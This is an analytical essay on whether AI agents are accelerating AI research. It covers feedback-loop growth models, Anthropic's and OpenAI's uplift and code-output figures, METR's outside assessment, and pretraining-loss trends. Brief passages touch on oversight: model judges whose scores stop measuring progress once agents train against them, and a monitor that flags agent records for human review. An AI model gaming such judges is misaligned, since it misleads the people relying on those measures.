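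Each new AI model would bring a burst of improvements followed by a stall. Total progress could still look smooth, because developers release models often and people keep making discoveries that open up new work for agents. This growth model also fits the NanoGPT tests, in which the agents' progress slowed.

The bursts add up to a self-sustaining loop only if the loop gain reaches one, which requires each set of improvements to let the next generation of agents make at least as much new improvement. Cunningham and Shetty assume that AI labour is abundant, so their model covers the difficulty of the work but not the number of agents available.

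AI research involves different kinds of work, and the benefit from AI to each kind probably follows an S-curve. Weak models contribute almost nothing, then each increase in ability brings a large gain, and finally little remains to improve. Data cleaning and bug fixing might start to benefit early, automated experiments later, and original ideas later still. The overall pace depends on how many kinds of work are in the steep part of their curves at once. Progress may jump if a new generation of models takes over several kinds of work that its predecessor couldn't do, but it slows if the new models mainly get better at jobs already near the top of their curves, even though they are more capable.

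This makes it risky to extrapolate from a recent acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and give two reasons why one might end. First, there may be little room for improvement. If code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Second, training may depend on two processes, only one of which AI improves. If each accounts for half the computing, eliminating all the computing for one only halves the total, as in Amdahl's law. The spurt then stalls unless AI also begins to improve the other process. They expect the largest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

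AI could also become much better at AI research while making slower progress elsewhere. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms, and computers have long been good at well-defined optimisation. Skills that depend on scarce real-world data might lag far behind.

### Two calibrations

Two papers from autumn 2026 put numbers on the whole loop, and both place it near the threshold.

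Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of each link in the feedback loop. They first assume returns to research of exactly 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of software efficiency more than doubles research effort. A doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so each point has to raise research effort by more than about 15% for progress to accelerate.

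To see whether it does, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model had no effect on productivity and that the newer one made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive. The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey, and they consider it too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. By this estimate, the loop had a little over half the strength it would need to sustain itself.

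The average may hide a recent change. If almost all of the gain came in the last eight points, the gain over those points would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing. However, making staff four times as productive doesn't quadruple research effort if experiments still need the same chips. Better evidence on uplift from surveys, lines of code or measured acceleration would improve the calibration only if researchers could convert it into a gain in total research effort.

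Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that simpler models combine. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute on the tasks it already handles. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle at all. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, so each gets less. Both therefore have to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

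No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In the main calibration, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The returns are 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, and each must exceed 1. Tadepalli also drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

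Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The estimate also leaves out two of the main objections, because the model counts as compute only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that run experiments or train new models. The capability figure probably overstates what AI can do. It rests on the lengths of 96 software and research tasks with clear measures of success, and agents that did well on tasks of that kind still failed to write a publishable paper. The more useful finding is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

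Both calibrations also assume a fixed supply of chips, though the supply has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Revenue from better models pays for more chips and data, which adds another, slower feedback loop. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if software improvements alone could never sustain the acceleration.

### Where automated labelling enters the equations

The simplest way automated labelling can affect the growth equation is by saving time. If labelling takes a tenth of the work, making it instant multiplies the growth rate by 1.11 at every level of *A*, so the developer reaches each later milestone in nine-tenths of the time it would have taken. But α, λ and β stay the same, so a loop that was slowing down continues to slow down. Improving the labeller further can't save more time, because labelling is already instant.

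Better labels can also raise *A* directly, because better data counts as better software in these models. For example, the filter behind FineWeb-Edu let a model learn more from the same amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues regard such filtering as a one-time boost, but they think post-training data has more room to grow, because AI could help design new reinforcement learning environments.

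For labelling to change the direction of the loop, labels would have to keep improving as the models do. Suppose better labels multiply the growth rate by *A*^δ, where δ measures how strongly each gain in the model improves its labels and how much the better labels help the next model. The condition for acceleration becomes

αλ + δ > β.

In the earlier example with β = 0.6, any δ above 0.1 would turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one. If label quality is fixed, δ = 0 and the condition stays the same, however cheap the labels are.

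The experiments with majority votes suggest that δ is close to zero when a model judges its own answers. Shafayat and colleagues got equally good results from fixed labels written by the original model. With a program as verifier, δ could be positive as long as the model keeps finding harder problems that it can sometimes solve. A researcher interviewed by Forethought proposed a way to achieve something similar on a much larger scale. A company could organise many copies of a model into a bureaucracy that does better work than any single copy, train the next model to match the group's output, and repeat. The method would still need some way to tell when the group's output was right.

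How much δ matters depends on how much progress comes from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Ho and Whitfill think that if this is true, a software explosion may be less likely. Much of the past improvement would then have come from material that people wrote or collected, which more AI labour can't simply multiply. But if models can now make equally useful data themselves, data's importance in past progress would imply a larger role for labelling in the loop. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate the effects of better data and better algorithms, which would be a first step towards estimating δ.

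## Company records and surveys of research speed

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the loop's strength at Anthropic relied on a staff survey in which employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If the true gain is twofold, the estimate falls from a little over half of the strength the loop would need to sustain itself to a little over a quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish records of how much work their researchers hand to agents. Most estimates of the productivity gain based on these records and on other surveys are lower than fourfold.

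### Eight times as much code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the rest includes code that other software generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

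A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value.

The total amount of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed level for the company's first four years, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

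Seven-eighths of this code would not exist at the 2024 rate, so the value of the increase depends on what the extra code does. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so Claude didn't save the company four years of labour.

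The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

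### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research an eightfold increase in code would allow. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. In the simplest version of his model,

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

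The answer might seem to depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If coding becomes *u* times faster, and researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, then

uplift = (½ + ½*u*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

and the amount of code rises by a factor of *u*^σ × uplift^(1 − σ). Setting that factor to eight gives the values below. The middle row uses the simpler equation, because the general one is undefined when σ is exactly 1.

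| Elasticity σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. When extra code is of little use without other work, researchers shift their time from coding to that work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same increase.

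This result depends on a new line of code being worth as much as an old one. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for tasks on which they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.6. If Claude's code is longer by the same factor, Anthropic's engineers produce the equivalent of 4.4 times as much code as before, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase than that. Claude was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and the newer models that raised it to eight times the old level don't seem much wordier.

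He also worries about code that is barely useful, and about researchers who spend more time coding than they should because coding with AI is fun. After allowing for these problems, his central estimate is about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and, by Kwa's simple formula, an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing such a firm conclusion from a single measure. Some of the extra code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers without speeding up research. Anthropic could settle much of this dispute by measuring how many lines it could delete from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do.

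Even a large uplift for researchers would speed up research by less, because experiments also need chips. Kwa weights labour at 0.55 and computing at 0.45. With the same chips, an uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Its staff's fourfold estimate was of their own output, so the two figures conflict less directly than they seem to.

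### Agent hours and finished tasks at OpenAI

Until June 2026, people in OpenAI's research organisation worked more hours in total than their agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

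In November, OpenAI updated its figures in a second *Research acceleration* report. By then, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher's use was $2,400 a day and use at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day.

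These figures measure what goes into research. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless approach adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in the same time. OpenAI acknowledges that spending can also rise because researchers choose more expensive models.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But the company had also acquired many more chips, so the increase might have happened without better agents.

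In August, OpenAI required its researchers to run Astra, its newest class of model, only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra within a set of reinforcement learning work fell by 59%. Work on other models expanded to use about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, which is consistent with OpenAI's research being limited more by chips than by ideas worth testing.

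Some of the best evidence that agents save labour is informal. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not take those questions to another channel staffed by people. Nobody was treating either number as a target, so both are harder to manipulate than a count of lines of code or tokens.

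OpenAI also estimates the share of tasks that agents finish without human intervention. That share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, as OpenAI warns. Suppose agents finish 60% of the easier tasks in a group and 10% of the harder ones. If the easier tasks go from 26% to 72% of the total, the average success rate rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. The average could also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before.

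The time saved by delegating a task to a model depends on how long the result takes to check, as well as on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a three-hour task takes half an hour to check, and a person has to redo every failure from the beginning. Delegating it then saves about 11 minutes on average at a 23% success rate and about 53 minutes at 46%, so doubling the success rate saves almost five times as much time. Even at 46%, the work is only 1.4 times as fast, though the saving could be larger in practice because a failed attempt may need only a hint. In OpenAI's September figures, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

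Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models.

In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Human direction matters because agents working without help still failed most tasks shorter than a day.

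### Models that grade the research

Both companies use models to grade whether other models completed their tasks. At Anthropic, a Claude model reads records of coding sessions and counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. Anthropic would have expected a person to take two to three days.

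A model judge can read far more sessions than people could, but it usually has no record of what happened later. Code that looks finished may contain a bug that spoils an experiment the following week. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome its classifier labels uncertain, and failures may be more common in these sessions than in the rest. Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% come from different tasks and different rules, so comparing them doesn't show which company has the better agents.

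Each of these verdicts is a label. If the judges are accurate enough, a developer could also use the verdicts as rewards to train a better research agent, and everyday research would then feed a data loop. But once agents had trained against the same judges, the judges' scores would no longer reliably measure progress.

Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past incidents at claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Those bugs had all reached users, so the reviewer can catch some that the earlier checks missed, but the test doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, and Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck.

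Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI does. Epoch AI devised the rating scale, which runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work.

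Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The index behind these figures weights each task by the human working time it takes, according to The Rundown AI.

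If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude also helps with most of the rest, but the index doesn't measure how much faster that makes it. A more general problem with measuring the fraction of work that AI does, according to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, is that AI changes what work a company does. A team might have Claude lead hundreds of minor clean-up jobs that nobody used to attempt, and the fraction could rise even though people did as much work as before.

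The same Anthropic release gives an example of automated grading. A monitoring system examines what agents have done and flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks. People review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, so models make nearly all of these judgements.

The companies disclose much less about how they produce training data. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "build" phase covers both code and datasets, but OpenAI doesn't discuss datasets separately in its September commentary. It picks out research code, technical help and the monitoring of runs, and notes that high-level planning remains a tiny part of what agents write. Neither that report nor Anthropic's from June gives the share of training labels that come from models. Other developers' published recipes are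 still better evidence about the data loop.

### Feeling faster

People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers, deciding at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown measured then no longer applies. The gap of 40 percentage points between developers' beliefs and the measured effect is still a reason to be careful with surveys. METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but such trials are becoming harder to carry out and interpret. The more AI helps, the more output is lost when people work without it. Developers may also choose tasks for the trial because AI makes them easy. METR's later pilot with Fable 5 avoided part of this problem because everyone had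 AI and worked on the same task.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. It asked them separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful work they deliver with it.

An increase in speed can differ greatly from an increase in value. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours, so AI made the researcher 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the researcher delivered no more value than in a normal week.

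The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI had raised the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold. On one of these questions, respondents estimated a 1.3-fold increase for March 2025 and a 2-fold increase for March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold increase by March 2027.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though that knowledge could also have made them too cautious. The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

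METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the tasks they now do, including tasks they took on only because AI made them quick. The March poll was worded to prevent this, but respondents may not have followed the wording. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of other people's work.

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people.

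The two answers also fit the growth equation that combines labour and compute. In that equation, losing 40% of the labour hurts as much as losing 30% of the compute if labour has a weight of about 0.41, which is not far from Ho and Whitfill's guess of one-third. Agents would then raise total research input by only about 23%. This is a rough inference from hypothetical answers, and people might value their colleagues for more than three months of output. Still, the question has an advantage over asking for a multiplier, because anyone who exaggerates has to imagine losing the colleagues or the chips.

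### From busier researchers to better models

The uplift estimates lead to quite different conclusions about the loop. The last column below shows the result of putting each estimate into Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, where 100% is the strength at which the loop would sustain itself.

| Source of the estimate | Gain per person | Share of the strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 56% |
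| METR's survey, speed | 3 | 45% |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 37% |
| METR's survey, value | 1.4–2 | 14–28% |
| OpenAI's headcount question | 1.7 | 21% |

Only the first and third rows concern Anthropic, and most of METR's respondents work elsewhere, so the comparison is loose. The figures in every row are too high if chips limit research. But estimates per person can miss research that agents do largely by themselves, and the gains may have grown since the spring. At OpenAI, the value of the median researcher's daily use of agents rose about fourfold between mid-August and October.

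Whether a loop sustains itself depends on how much each new model adds to research, which a single survey can't measure. Anthropic, however, has published code figures for three consecutive quarters. Output per person was about 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two. By Kwa's simple formula, these correspond to uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8, so the second increase was half the size of the first. The smaller second increase could easily be an accident of timing, because there are only two increases to compare and Mythos Preview arrived between the first two measurements. To estimate loop gain from such a series, Anthropic would also have to show how much of each model's improvement came from the extra research.

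OpenAI's interviews describe more directly how one model helped build another. The Rundown AI reports that researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement, though one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If these recollections are accurate, agents have begun to contribute to the part of research that they handled worst in tests. To establish a feedback loop, OpenAI would still need to know how much the insights Codex helped produce improved GPT-6.2 Astra, and whether agents running on that model contribute more to the next one.

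## Measurements of whether capabilities are improving faster

If each model speeds up the development of its successor, test results should eventually improve faster. These results don't depend on what researchers believe about their own productivity, but they can improve faster for many other reasons, including more chips. By late 2026, Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's models were getting better at predicting text about seven times as fast as before. The two rates measure different things, and how much AI contributed to either speedup is in dispute.

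### How a capabilities index works

No single test can track several years of progress, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. A capabilities index combines many tests into one scale by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the method for an index based on mathematics questions. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

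1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software then finds the values that best reproduce all the recorded results.

With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right 50% of the time. A model is right 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 95% if it is three units higher. Estimated ability can therefore keep rising steadily while the score on any one test flattens near 100%. The method can also compare two models that took no tests in common, as long as models released between them took some tests from each set.

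The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Changing the units doesn't affect the ratio of two rates of improvement, but stretching one part of the scale would. If models improve "twice as fast" on the index, they gain twice as many points a year, but their usefulness may not grow twice as fast.

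Cunningham and colleagues equate about 4.5 points on the index with a doubling of software efficiency, so even a straight line means efficiency is growing exponentially. A steeper straight line means faster exponential growth.

The rate of improvement has risen before. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, a skill that developers strengthen with reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that the rate rose by 90% in April 2024. Agents could do little AI research at the time, so a new training method can evidently roughly double the rate without much help from a research loop.

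### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

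METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
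|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The second row extends lower than the confidence interval because the interval covers only noise within the main analysis, not uncertainty about which analysis is right.

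METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the 1.4 figure would be a poor measure of Anthropic's own progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

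Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the supporting analysis is redacted. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

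Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the benchmark figures. The attribution to AI is harder to assess, because it depends on the judgement of people who saw evidence that nobody else outside the company has seen.

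Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

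### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. She uses three steps to estimate a labour uplift of perhaps tenfold.

She starts by treating capability as effective compute, the product of training compute and software improvements. When two quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add. If software supplied a share *s* of the earlier growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve

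1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if software supplied half of the growth, and 2.5 times if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

She then uses the production function from the growth models, with equal weights for labour and experimental compute. If experimental compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is a factor of between 4 and 9.

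Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to offset the growing difficulty, but human staff numbers can't suddenly grow much faster, so AI must provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift might need to be about 10-fold, though it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff have informally reported a 12-fold uplift from internal models, which she considers surprisingly close to her estimate.

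The tenfold figure refers to speed. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten working days while everyone else lives through one. Ten people working in parallel rarely achieve ten times as much as one person, because they duplicate work and wait for one another.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. This example uses METR's figures of 1.9 for the pace and 80% for AI's share, and assumes that software supplied half of the earlier growth. If the earlier pace is 1, software contributed 0.5. The acceleration adds 0.9, of which AI accounts for 0.72 and other software improvements for 0.18. Software progress is then 1.4 with AI and 0.68 without it, a ratio of about 2.1. Squaring the unrounded ratio gives an uplift of 4.2. The table repeats the calculation with other inputs, and its last column uses Ho and Whitfill's lower guess for the weight of labour.

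| Overall pace | Share of acceleration due to AI | Software speed-up from AI | Uplift, labour weight ½ | Uplift, labour weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 2.7 | 7.2 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |

In Kwa (2026), an uplift of only about 3.5 is enough to double the pace of research if labour has a weight of 0.55, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested. This figure differs from Cotra's mostly because Kwa considers the speed of research itself, while Cotra considers total capability, which also depends on training compute that AI hasn't accelerated.

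None of the figures in the table includes Cotra's third step, which could matter more than she allows. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, the returns to research are 1, and software now improves 2.5 times as fast. After six months, software is 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been on the old trend. Research input must then be multiplied by 2.5 for the faster pace and by 2.3 to offset the harder ideas. Squaring the product gives a labour uplift of about 32. With returns of 1.9, the uplift is still about 15.

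Such large uplifts are hard to reconcile with the estimates from the first half of 2026, which mostly ran from 1.4 to 4. Anthropic's models have improved since then, and researchers may now get far more help from them. But the 12-fold figure is an informal self-report, a kind of evidence that has overstated uplift before. AI may also account for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or research may depend less on extra labour than the equation assumes. Choosing better experiments, for example, could make the same chips more productive. The calculation is more useful for checking whether these claims are consistent than for establishing that researchers have become ten times as fast.

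### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Researchers run the model on text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

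In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers use this measure to agree on limits to the pace of progress. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

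The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Dividing by such a small slope makes the ratio unreliable. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate as about 4 to 10, depending on how METR fits the trend.

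OpenAI's models became much more capable during those three flat years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss therefore doesn't measure most of what post-training adds.

The reverse happened in 2026, when loss began to fall quickly but, according to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own index showed a matching change. METR's index, which covers public models, appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. Under this hypothesis, progress in that skill can raise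 benchmark scores while loss stays the same, so a slowdown in one kind of progress could hide an acceleration in the other.

Anthropic published its own loss record on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than in OpenAI's record, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling. The companies tested their models on different text, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

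The measurement itself has problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The sample is also all code, so a model trained on more code could do better on it without being better at predicting other text.

### Rival explanations

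#### More computing power

Training compute was growing quickly both before and after October 2025. Steady growth would produce a steady slope, and only faster growth would make it steeper. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster at Anthropic. The supporting figures are not public, but this is probably the more reliable of METR's two judgements because compute is easier to count than AI's contribution. More chips for experiments could still have sped up research without making the training runs larger.

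The case that computing power explains the faster improvement is stronger at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together, and METR's fitted line bends at almost the same time.

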